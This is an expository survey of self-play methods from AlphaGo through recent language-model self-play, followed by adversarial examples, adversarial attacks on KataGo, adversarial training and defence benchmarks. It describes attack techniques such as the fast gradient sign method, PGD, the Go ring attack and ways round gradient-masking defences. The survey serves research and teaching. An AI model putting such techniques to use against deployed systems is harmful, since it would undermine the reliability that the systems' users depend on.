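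Adversarial losses are still used as components of other systems. Many image generators run diffusion on a compressed version of the picture, and developers often train the compressor partly against a discriminator so that decompressed images look sharp. They also use discriminators to train diffusion models to finish in one or a few steps instead of dozens, and to make synthetic speech sound less muffled. The discriminator improves detail or speed in these systems, but image generators do most of their learning about what pictures contain without one.

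### Self-play as a loop

Go was too large for the methods that had worked in chess. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no program can search every possible game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, DeepMind's solution. A policy network suggests promising moves, a value network estimates who is winning, and a Monte Carlo tree search uses both to look ahead, concentrating on the moves that seem best so far.

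AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict human experts' moves from 30 million positions played on an online Go server. A copy of that network then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself and adjusted its parameters to favour moves from games it had won. The copy beat the original more than 80% of the time when neither used search. However, the weaker original worked better inside the full program, perhaps because human players consider a wider range of moves.

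Self-play helped AlphaGo mainly as a source of data. When DeepMind trained the value network on human games, it memorised their outcomes, and its error on new positions was 0.37, nearly twice its error on the training set. DeepMind then trained the network on 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play, and the error on new positions fell to 0.234.

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games altogether. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started it from random play and ran a loop:

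- **Play.** The current program plays both sides of a game.
- **Search.** Before each move it runs 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by its network. The search usually settles on a stronger move than the network would have chosen alone.
- **Learning.** The network adjusts its parameters to predict both the search's preferences and the eventual winner. If it gave a move 40% and the search gave it 70%, training pushes the 40% up.
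- **Replacement.** The new network plays the old one. If it wins at least 55% of the games, it takes over and generates the next games.

The opponent matters here, but the network learns from the search. In each round, it learns to recognize without searching something that previously took 1,600 simulations to find. The next search then starts from better guesses and finds better moves.

AlphaZero, the 2017 successor, simplified the loop by continually updating one network, without requiring a new version to beat the old one before replacing it. It also learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero took four hours of training to overtake the champion chess program Stockfish, under two to overtake the champion shogi program Elmo, and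 eight to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Generating four hours' worth of those games on a single chip would take about 2.3 years.

### Where the strength came from

Go programs, like chess players, have Elo ratings, in which only differences matter:

expected share of points = 1 / (1 + 10^(−rating gap / 400))

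A player rated 200 points above its opponent should score about 76%. All the ratings below except Crazy Stone's come from a tournament in the AlphaGo Zero paper. Crazy Stone was a leading earlier program, and its rating comes from a chart by DeepMind (2017).

| Program | Elo | Learned from | Hardware during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | about 1,900 | Earlier methods | No graphics chips |
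| AlphaGo Fan, October 2015 | 3,144 | Human games and self-play | 176 graphics chips |
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | 3,739 | Human games and self-play | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 4,858 | Human games and self-play | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | 5,185 | Self-play only | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | Self-play only | Not given |

The best human player, Ke Jie, had a rating of about 3,700 according to the World Economic Forum (2017), so AlphaGo Zero finished roughly 1,500 points above him. Switching off search during play lowers its rating by 2,130 points, about two thirds of its lead over Crazy Stone. Without search, the network plays almost as well as AlphaGo Fan did with search, but it would lose heavily to a top professional. The network's strength also comes from search, because it learned from the search's choices. In *ELF OpenGo*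 (2019), an open reimplementation, doubling the amount of search still added about 200 points to the finished program's rating.

Network design explains much of the rest. The AlphaGo Zero team trained four designs on the same self-play games. Switching to residual networks, which let information skip past layers, added over 600 points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added around 600 more. The difference between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero is 1,446 points. The two gains might not simply add together in a full training run, but they are too large for self-play to account for most of that difference.

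AlphaGo Master used essentially the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but also had human games and hand-built features, and it was rated 327 Elo points lower. Human knowledge had become a slight handicap. This is a striking result about learning without teachers, but it doesn't measure what self-play added, because both programs used it.

Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to do nothing but imitate human experts, which is the closest thing to a comparison without an opponent. The imitator was stronger at first, but within 24 hours the self-taught player was beating it, despite being worse at predicting human moves. Self-play isn't limited by the skill of human experts, which imitation can't easily exceed. The two players didn't use equal compute, so the result supports self-play but doesn't show how large its advantage is.

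AlphaZero's advantage also depends on how good the existing programs were. *Truth from Zero* (2017) reports that it won 28 games against Stockfish in chess, drew 72 and lost none. That is 64% of the points, equivalent to a lead of only about 100 Elo, although frequent draws compress ratings at this level. Against Elmo in shogi, it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8, equivalent to a lead of about 400 Elo. Chess programs had been improving for decades, while strong shogi programs were newer. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, describes AlphaZero's generality as the surprising part, because one design mastered three games that had each needed a specialised program.

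### Whether AlphaGo was a jump

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil in October 2015. According to the AlphaGo paper, people had thought such a win was at least a decade away.

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay published the day before the match with Lee Sedol in March 2016, Miles Brundage accepted that AlphaGo was impressive but argued that comparing it directly with earlier programs exaggerates how sudden the progress was. Crazy Stone and its rivals came from tiny teams and ran on a few dozen processors. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, and its largest version ran on 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. The smallest version DeepMind tested, with one graphics chip, was rated around 2,200, only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, and adding hardware took the same program from amateur to professional strength.

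Brundage also said that other programs were already improving quickly with neural networks. Facebook's had gained two or three amateur ranks in a few months. He knew of no proper survey showing that experts had predicted a decade, and one specialist he asked in 2015 had said five years at most. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year early. Progress had slowed in between, so Brundage thought AlphaGo might be "a few years ahead of schedule" on reported performance, and perhaps not ahead at all after adjusting for money, hardware and data.

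Hardware was necessary for AlphaGo's lead over other Go programs, but it can't have been sufficient. The strongest evidence for this is how well AlphaGo did on one machine. With 48 processors and eight graphics chips, it won 494 of 495 games against other programs and was rated roughly 1,000 Elo points above Crazy Stone. The distributed version, with 176 graphics chips, beat the single-machine version 77% of the time, a difference of about 210 points. Facebook's program could use 64 graphics chips and was still much weaker.

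Whether that lead meets AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a jump depends on how fast programs had been improving. AlphaGo Fan was about 1,240 points above Crazy Stone, and the AlphaGo paper equates one amateur rank with about 230 points, so the lead was a little over five ranks. If programs had been gaining one rank a year, the lead equaled about five years of progress. At half a rank a year, it equaled close to eleven, just over the threshold before subtracting the time since the previous record. Both rates are illustrative assumptions, but Yamashita's near miss fits the faster one better.

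The two years after the Fan Hui match look more like a change in the rate of progress. AlphaGo gained 2,041 points between October 2015 and October 2017, or more than four ranks a year. The hardware it needed during play shrank over the same period, so Brundage's objection about hardware applies better to the first AlphaGo than to its successors. He had also written that he would think more highly of these methods if self-play alone proved sufficient, which AlphaGo Zero then showed. His point about effort still applies to every version. A rich company had entered a field of small teams, a situation in which Christiano expects surprises.

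### Strength rises smoothly with compute

If self-play produced sudden insights, a graph of playing strength against compute should show spikes. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) looked for them in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex has simple rules, and enlarging the board makes it harder. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and had them play each other.

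On every board, the best rating for a given amount of compute followed the same shape. It stayed flat at random play, climbed steadily, then levelled off at perfect play. In the climbing part:

rating gain ≈ 500 × log₁₀(compute ratio)

In Jones's experiments with the board game Hex, ten times the compute adds 500 Elo points, and doubling it adds about 150, enough to win roughly two games in three. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9 × 9 board needs about 118,000 times as much as a 3 × 3 board. Results on small boards predicted those on larger ones well. Jones found no sudden jumps in performance, though he cautions that this could be peculiar to Hex.

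Gains from training against an opponent seem to follow regular patterns in more than one game. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) finds such patterns in the board games Connect Four and Pentago, and AlphaGo Zero's learning curve was also smooth. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that this regularity lets a developer choose a playing strength in advance and budget for it.

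Jones also found that training and search are partly interchangeable. A program trained with ten times more compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search per move. A developer can therefore make a program stronger by using more compute once, during training, or on every move. Makers of reasoning models now have a similar choice.

These results limit what self-play can explain, because a smooth curve gives a sudden gain only if somebody sharply increases compute, as with language models. At the Hex rate of 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, AlphaGo Fan's lead over Crazy Stone would take about 300 times the compute. That rate may not hold for Go, and Crazy Stone used a different method, but a well-funded newcomer could plausibly have made much of that increase in one project.

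### Language models that set their own problems

Since 2025 several groups have tried the same loop on language models. In Absolute Zero (2025), one model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes small programming puzzles, such as predicting a program's output, and the solver tries to answer them. The system checks the answers by running the code. The proposer is rewarded most for puzzles the solver only occasionally gets right, and not at all for those it always or never solves.

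A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way gained about 10 percentage points on an average of coding and maths tests. That figure compares the model with itself before training, so it includes whatever gain any reinforcement learning would have produced. The model led the best similar models trained on problems written by people by under 2 points, so its main achievement was to match them without using such problems.

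SPIRAL, also from 2025, has a model play simple two-player games against itself, including a three-card poker game. Training on that game alone improved scores on maths and general reasoning tests by around 8%, more than imitating 25,000 expert games did. Without a correction for the two players' unequal chances of winning, however, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and its gains collapsed. Researchers at Meta have applied the idea to software by having a model insert bugs into working programs and then learn to repair them. They report that this raised scores on a standard test of fixing real bugs by about 10 points and worked better than training on issues written by people.

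R-Zero, a related method, shows how this loop can stall. It also has one model set problems and another solve them, but the problems are in maths and no program checks the answers. Instead, the solver's most common answer counts as correct. As the problems got harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were correct fell from about 79% to 63%, so the solver was increasingly trained on its own wrong answers.

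### Why a referee makes the difference

The rules of Go determine who won, however strange the moves were, and a computer can apply them without error using very little computation. A program can therefore play 29 million games and get a correct result from each one. A GAN's generator is trained to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real, but the discriminator is still learning too. A picture that passes may be realistic, or it may exploit a blind spot in the discriminator. R-Zero's majority vote has the same weakness. Code is closer to Go because a computer can check it by running it, which is probably why self-play for language models has concentrated on programming, maths and games.

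An evenly matched opponent also makes each result more informative. If a player wins with probability p, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the sides are equal and about 0.01 when one side wins 99% of the time. A player therefore learns almost nothing from a game against a much weaker opponent. Self-play keeps the sides equal automatically. Absolute Zero has to recreate this balance through the proposer's rewards, which works only as long as the model can invent puzzles at the edge of its ability.

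For most of what people want from AI, such as a good essay or sound legal advice, no rule decides which answer is better. Developers can train a model to act as judge, but that model can be fooled. Even with a perfect judge, training guarantees strength only against the kind of play seen in training, and attackers have found odd strategies that beat very strong Go programs.

Strength in one game does not carry over to the next. DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each of chess, shogi and Go, starting each from random play. Brundage had already described this pattern in 2016 as progress towards general methods for building narrow systems. In SPIRAL, training language models on card games improved their maths. This is an early sign that skills may transfer more in language models, probably because their earlier training covered a lot of maths.

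## Adversarial examples and what they show about capability

A year after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues got it to label pictures of other things as ostriches (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013). They took pictures that AlexNet classified correctly and altered them so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. Such mistakes make it fair to ask how much the network had really learned to do.

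### How to find an adversarial example

Training normally adjusts a network's parameters to lower the loss on a fixed set of pictures. Szegedy and colleagues instead kept the parameters fixed and changed the picture. They chose a wrong label, such as "ostrich", and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network output that label, by adjusting a penalty on the size of the change. In 64 pictures altered this way for AlexNet, the typical change per pixel was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

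The search succeeded for every network and picture tested. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel made a network misclassify every digit. With random noise about 16 times as large, people could hardly read the digits, but a network still classified about half of them correctly.

Examples made to fool one network could also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the digit collection and tested one on examples made to fool the other. Its error rate rose from about 2% to 6%, and to 43% when they enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel. Random noise of that size left the error rate below 3%.

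### Why tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples were rare pockets scattered densely among normal pictures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation, which starts with a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

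Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε (epsilon). To raise the score as far as possible, she adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one. Each change then adds ε times the size of that weight, so:

largest shift = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The shift grows with the number of inputs, although no single input changes by more than ε. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is one brightness step, or 1/255, the score shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, which is about 5.9. If the logistic function turns the score into a probability, a score of −3 gives 5%, and the attack raises that to 95%.

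Random noise raises or lowers each input regardless of its weight, so most of the effects cancel out. The typical total effect grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. Here it is about 0.015 (0.01 × √150,528 / 255), which would leave the probability at 5%. A small picture of a digit has only 784 inputs. Even a perfectly aimed change of one brightness step would shift its score by just 0.03, so attacks on digits need larger changes.

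Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. An attacker can therefore treat the network as linear near a given picture and use the gradient in place of the weights:

altered picture = picture + ε × sign(gradient of the loss for that picture)

The fast gradient sign method needs only one round of back-propagation. When it changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The error rate of a linear classifier trained to distinguish 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

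The linear explanation also accounts for why the same example fools different networks. Networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change that fools one tends to fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a simple linear network digits that had been altered to fool a deep one. When both networks were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

The explanation is incomplete, though. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* called it "currently generally accepted" in 2016. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicted the explanation's main assumption when it found that networks were less linear along the path from a picture to its adversarial version than along a random path. The arithmetic still shows how small changes can add up to a large effect, but it doesn't explain why networks become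 so sensitive to these patterns.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks are sensitive to these patterns because the patterns help them get the right answer. In their terms, a feature is any number f(x) computed from a picture x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1:

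- A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero.
- It is robust if that average stays above zero even after the worst change an attacker may make.

Suppose a measure of ear shape is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and a measure of a faint texture is +0.05 for dogs and −0.05 for cats. Either measure separates the two animals perfectly. If an attacker can shift either one by 0.1, ear shape still identifies the animal correctly, but texture can indicate the wrong one. The texture is useful but not robust, and ordinary training does not discourage a model from using it.

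To test this, Ilyas and colleagues created a training set that looks mislabelled. They took a picture, say of a dog, and picked another class at random, say "cat". They altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", though to a person it was still obviously a dog. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network only on the altered pictures, and tested it on normal pictures with the correct labels.

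| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, correctly labelled | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with each class relabelled as the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The last row is the most surprising. If every dog is labeled "frog", for instance, a network that learns what dogs look like will call normal dogs frogs. The new network still classified many normal images correctly, so it must have learned from the alterations.

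Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the CIFAR-10 pictures to keep mainly the features used by a network trained to resist attacks. A network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt pictures reached 85.4% accuracy on normal pictures and 48% under a small attack. A network trained on the originals reached only 4.5% under the same attack, so the weakness comes partly from the training data.

The patterns networks pick up are real regularities that carry over to new pictures, so a high test score isn't due to chance. But a high score is poor evidence that a network recognises a dog by the features people notice. A pattern people can't see might also disappear in pictures from another camera, and a test set drawn from the same collection as the training set wouldn't reveal that.

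### Rival explanations

Some adversarial examples don't seem to involve useful features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that a new network can't use to learn to classify normal pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of parameters. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the invisible patterns are, arguing that if they were as good as natural features, networks should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

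The patterns may also be less alien than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes that fool several different networks and found shapes people could recognise, including a frog.

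A newer explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions to store them in. A ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, distinguishes 1,000 ImageNet classes using 512 numbers. Each feature is a direction in the space those numbers define, and 1,000 directions can't all be at right angles in 512 dimensions, so they overlap. What the network reads off for one feature therefore includes a little of the others:

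reading for feature j = its own strength + sum of (strength of each other feature × its overlap with j)

Suppose the "ostrich" feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 unrelated features. A normal picture contains only a few of them, so they add little to the ostrich reading. An attacker who adds 0.1 of each raises the reading by 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1, as much as a full-strength ostrich would. The linear explanation uses the same arithmetic, with pixels instead of features.

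In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, using tiny networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 units. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, apart from a dip at one arrangement of features. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, they could test only the effect of this training, using an indirect measure of superposition, and again found a reduction. They conclude that superposition is at least one cause of the vulnerability and may be the main one.

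Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the attacks themselves. In small artificial networks, they used the overlaps between features to calculate the most damaging change to an input, then ran a standard attack to search for one. The two changes pointed in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random changes scored 0. The share of attacks that worked on both of two separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks arranged their features more alike. They claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

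These explanations are mostly compatible. Small changes to an input add up, networks use patterns people can't see, and overlapping features give an attacker many ways to alter any one of them. If superposition explains much of the fragility, then networks are fragile partly because they fit so much knowledge into a limited size.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Adversarial weaknesses should be hard to find in Go, because a player can only place a stone or pass, and a self-play program has faced an opponent throughout its training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns much as AlphaZero does.

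The researchers trained their attacker by a similar method, but against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but had no access to its parameters. The attacker started by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo, then faced later versions and finally ones that searched further ahead.

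The first attacker took 0.13% as much compute to train as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Winning this way looks like a technicality. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a second attacker.

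The second attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until just before the capture. The attacker won every game when KataGo played without search. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

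Yet the attacker is a poor Go player. By the Elo formula, a 97% score against KataGo would put it about 600 points above KataGo, but it loses to human amateurs who wouldn't stand a chance against KataGo. No single rating for the attacker fits both results. Ratings measure strength against the usual range of opponents, and the attacker lies outside that range.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

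### How the defences fared

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they trained a new attacker and then trained KataGo to beat it, repeating this for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small local areas. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

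| Defended program | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same program, new "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. The other attacks in the table all capture a ring, and they differ in the ring's size, its place on the board or the stones inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to deal with, but KataGo seems to have had to learn them separately.

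The defences did make new attacks harder to find, and each hardened program almost always beat the attackers it had trained against. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81% of games when the program ran 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when the program ran 4,096. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually close the gap, although finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them.

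The vision transformer failed too, so the convolutional design is unlikely to be the cause, and self-play is a leading candidate. A program that plays only against opponents that evaluate positions the same way may never explore the positions that both sides get wrong.

### What the same pictures do to people

People are far less sensitive to such changes, though not immune to them. Goodfellow and colleagues note that people can easily read digits altered by a quarter of the brightness range, the same change that made their network fail on 89.4% of them. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Neither did, but people chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance. This was a slight bias in a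 forced choice, whereas a network may classify an altered picture as a cat with high confidence.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the networks. An attacker can calculate exactly which changes will fool a network, but nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain, so researchers test people on pictures designed to fool machines. It would be fairer to compare people with a network that the attacker didn't design the pictures for. In Szegedy and colleagues' digit experiment, the smallest changes that fooled one network every time raised the error rate of another network, trained on different images of digits, only from about 2% to 6%. People may also have weaknesses of their own, but nobody has a comparable way to search for them.

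### Which weaknesses recur in recent work

Researchers have reproduced the basic effect in current network designs, but mostly at small scale. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers from scratch on small images and found the attack patterns they had predicted. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied self-play agents in seven small environments, including simplified poker, and let an adversary remove some of their legal moves. Chosen removals did more damage than random ones. In one family of poker games, the gap widened from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. More training didn't help the agents recover.

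These results show that the weakness persists in newer designs, but they don't measure how severe it is in the largest models of 2025 and 2026. The newest KataGo that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and their attacks were on Go programs, not language models.

### Whether fragility refutes a step change

Adversarial examples are good evidence that image classifiers do not learn the concepts behind their labels. Whether classifiers have become much better at labelling pictures is a separate question. The argument from fragility is that a system which fails so absurdly never had the ability, so the apparent leap was an illusion. Goodfellow and colleagues came close to this argument in 2014, when they compared image classifiers to a "Potemkin village", a convincing front with nothing behind it, but they were discussing whether networks learn the underlying concepts.

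Two different error rates are involved:

average error = share of normal inputs the system gets wrong

worst-case error = share of inputs that some allowed change makes the system get wrong

In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average error of about 5%, but its worst-case error was 100% when images were changed by around two brightness steps per value. Halving the average error wouldn't necessarily reduce the worst-case error. AlexNet is a real example, because its gain in the ImageNet contest remained valid after researchers discovered that it could be made to label other images as ostriches.

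The simple linear classifiers that Szegedy, Goodfellow and their colleagues tested were just as easy to fool with adversarial examples as newer methods. Image recognition therefore became much more accurate while remaining about as vulnerable to these attacks. If older methods had resisted them, it would be reasonable to discount the gain in accuracy for the loss of reliability.

Go is a harder case for anyone who argues that there has been a step change, because the aim of the game is to beat an opponent. A program that loses to a weak player using a known trick hasn't mastered Go in every sense. The ring attack therefore limits the sense in which KataGo is "superhuman", but KataGo still beats professionals in normal games, which earlier programs couldn't do.

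Fragility matters most for threshold crossings, because its effect depends on who chooses the inputs. A spam filter that misses 1% of ordinary spam may be good enough until a spammer finds a wording that gets through and uses it in every message. The filter then misses all of his spam. His changes can be visible, since swapping in synonyms or misspelling a few words can fool a text classifier without confusing the reader. Professionals can keep using KataGo to analyse their games because they aren't trying to trick it, but a tournament organiser who offered prize money for beating it could lose the money to anyone who had learned the ring attack.

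## Whether adversarial training and scale remove the fragility

The obvious remedy for adversarial examples is to train on them. Developers began trying this in 2014, mostly with the one-step fast gradient sign attack. But a network trained that way could learn to handle only the narrow set of changes that this attack makes, and remain vulnerable to attacks that take several steps.

### Training against the worst change

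Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started by defining what a resistant network should achieve. It should have the lowest possible loss after an attacker has made the worst change she is allowed to make to each picture:

min over parameters: average of [max over allowed δ: loss(x + δ, y)]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label and δ (delta) is the change. On CIFAR-10, the attacker may move each colour value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, which is now the standard limit for this test. One round of training goes like this:

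1. The program changes each picture in a batch at random, within the limit.
2. It calculates how the loss depends on each colour value, and moves every value by 2 brightness steps in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than 8 steps from the original, the program moves it back to the limit. It does steps 2 and 3 seven times.
4. It keeps the altered pictures fixed, pairs them with their correct labels, and adjusts the network's parameters by ordinary gradient descent.

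Steps 1 to 3 make up an attack called projected gradient descent, or PGD. Suppose a colour value starts at 100 and the random change takes it to 103. If the loss keeps rising with brightness, the attack moves the value to 105, then 107, then 109, which step 3 cuts back to 108.

Step 4 does not account for the worst change being different once the parameters have moved. By Danskin's theorem, this is harmless if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for real networks, but the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily in training.

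The attack might also miss the worst change to a picture. To check, Mądry and colleagues attacked each of several pictures from 100,000 random starting points. The attacks produced many different altered pictures with nearly the same loss. They took this as evidence that no other attack based on gradients would do much better, but granted that a few much worse changes could exist where such attacks rarely find them.

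### What the resistance costs

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model still gets right under a stated attack with a stated size limit. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 45.8% robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack and 56.1% against a one-step attack, so testing with only the weaker attack would have overstated its robust accuracy by about ten points. Their network for handwritten digits stayed above 89% under much larger changes.

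A CIFAR-10 network of this design classified 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks rely on patterns that are useful but easy to disturb. If so, some loss of accuracy is expected, because adversarial training discourages networks from using those patterns. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust networks with normally trained ones, finds that the gap in accuracy is smaller for recent robust networks than for early ones but still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes.

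Adversarial training also takes more compute, since every step of the attack requires its own pass through the network. With a ten-step attack, one training update takes about nine times as much compute as usual. The network has to be larger too. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some that could learn the task with ordinary training gave every picture the same label.

### The CIFAR-10 record since 2017

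*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public leaderboard of robust networks. It scores each network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers the score if anyone finds a more damaging attack on that network. The table shows the best entry for each year in which the CIFAR-10 record rose. Mądry and colleagues' network scores slightly lower here than in their own test because AutoAttack is stronger than the attacks they used.

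| Year | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on normal pictures | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.0% | 87.1% | PGD training |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% | Extra unlabelled pictures |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% | Larger network, extra pictures |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% | Different ways of varying the pictures |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% | 50 million synthetic pictures, revised network design |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% | More synthetic pictures, better balance of size and data |

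The 2024 entry was still first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026).

Nothing after 2019 looks like a jump. The record for accuracy under attack rose by 7.7 percentage points a year from 2017 to 2019, and every later record was below the average pace up to that point. Measured by the logarithm of the error, the 2020 record was a few weeks ahead of the earlier pace and the others were behind it. The error took seven years to fall by roughly half, from 56% to 26%, while the winning error in the ImageNet contest, where nobody was attacking the networks, fell from 28% to under 4% in five years.

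The first row is the best candidate for a jump. A normally trained network scores 0% on this test, so PGD training, which was a new method, added 44 points at once. But there is no earlier trend to compare this gain with. AI Impacts' method needs at least two earlier data points, and there is no reliable record from before 2017 because researchers had tested earlier defences with weaker attacks.

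Much of the later progress came from brute-force scaling. The researchers who trained the 2020 record holder also trained other versions of it. The large network scored 57.1% without extra pictures and 65.9% with them, while a smaller network scored 62.8% with the extra pictures. In this comparison, more data added about nine points and a larger network added about three.

### Records that stronger attacks erased

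Several defences seemed to do much better than this, until someone attacked them properly. An attack that follows gradients fails if the defence makes the gradients useless, even if the network is as fragile as before. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways this can happen:

- The defence contains a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding every colour value to a few levels.
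- It alters the picture or the network at random, so the gradient is different each time.
- It passes the picture through so many rounds of processing that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

An attacker can get around all three, for example by calculating the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, or by averaging it over many random runs. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one leading conference that year and found that seven relied on such effects. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

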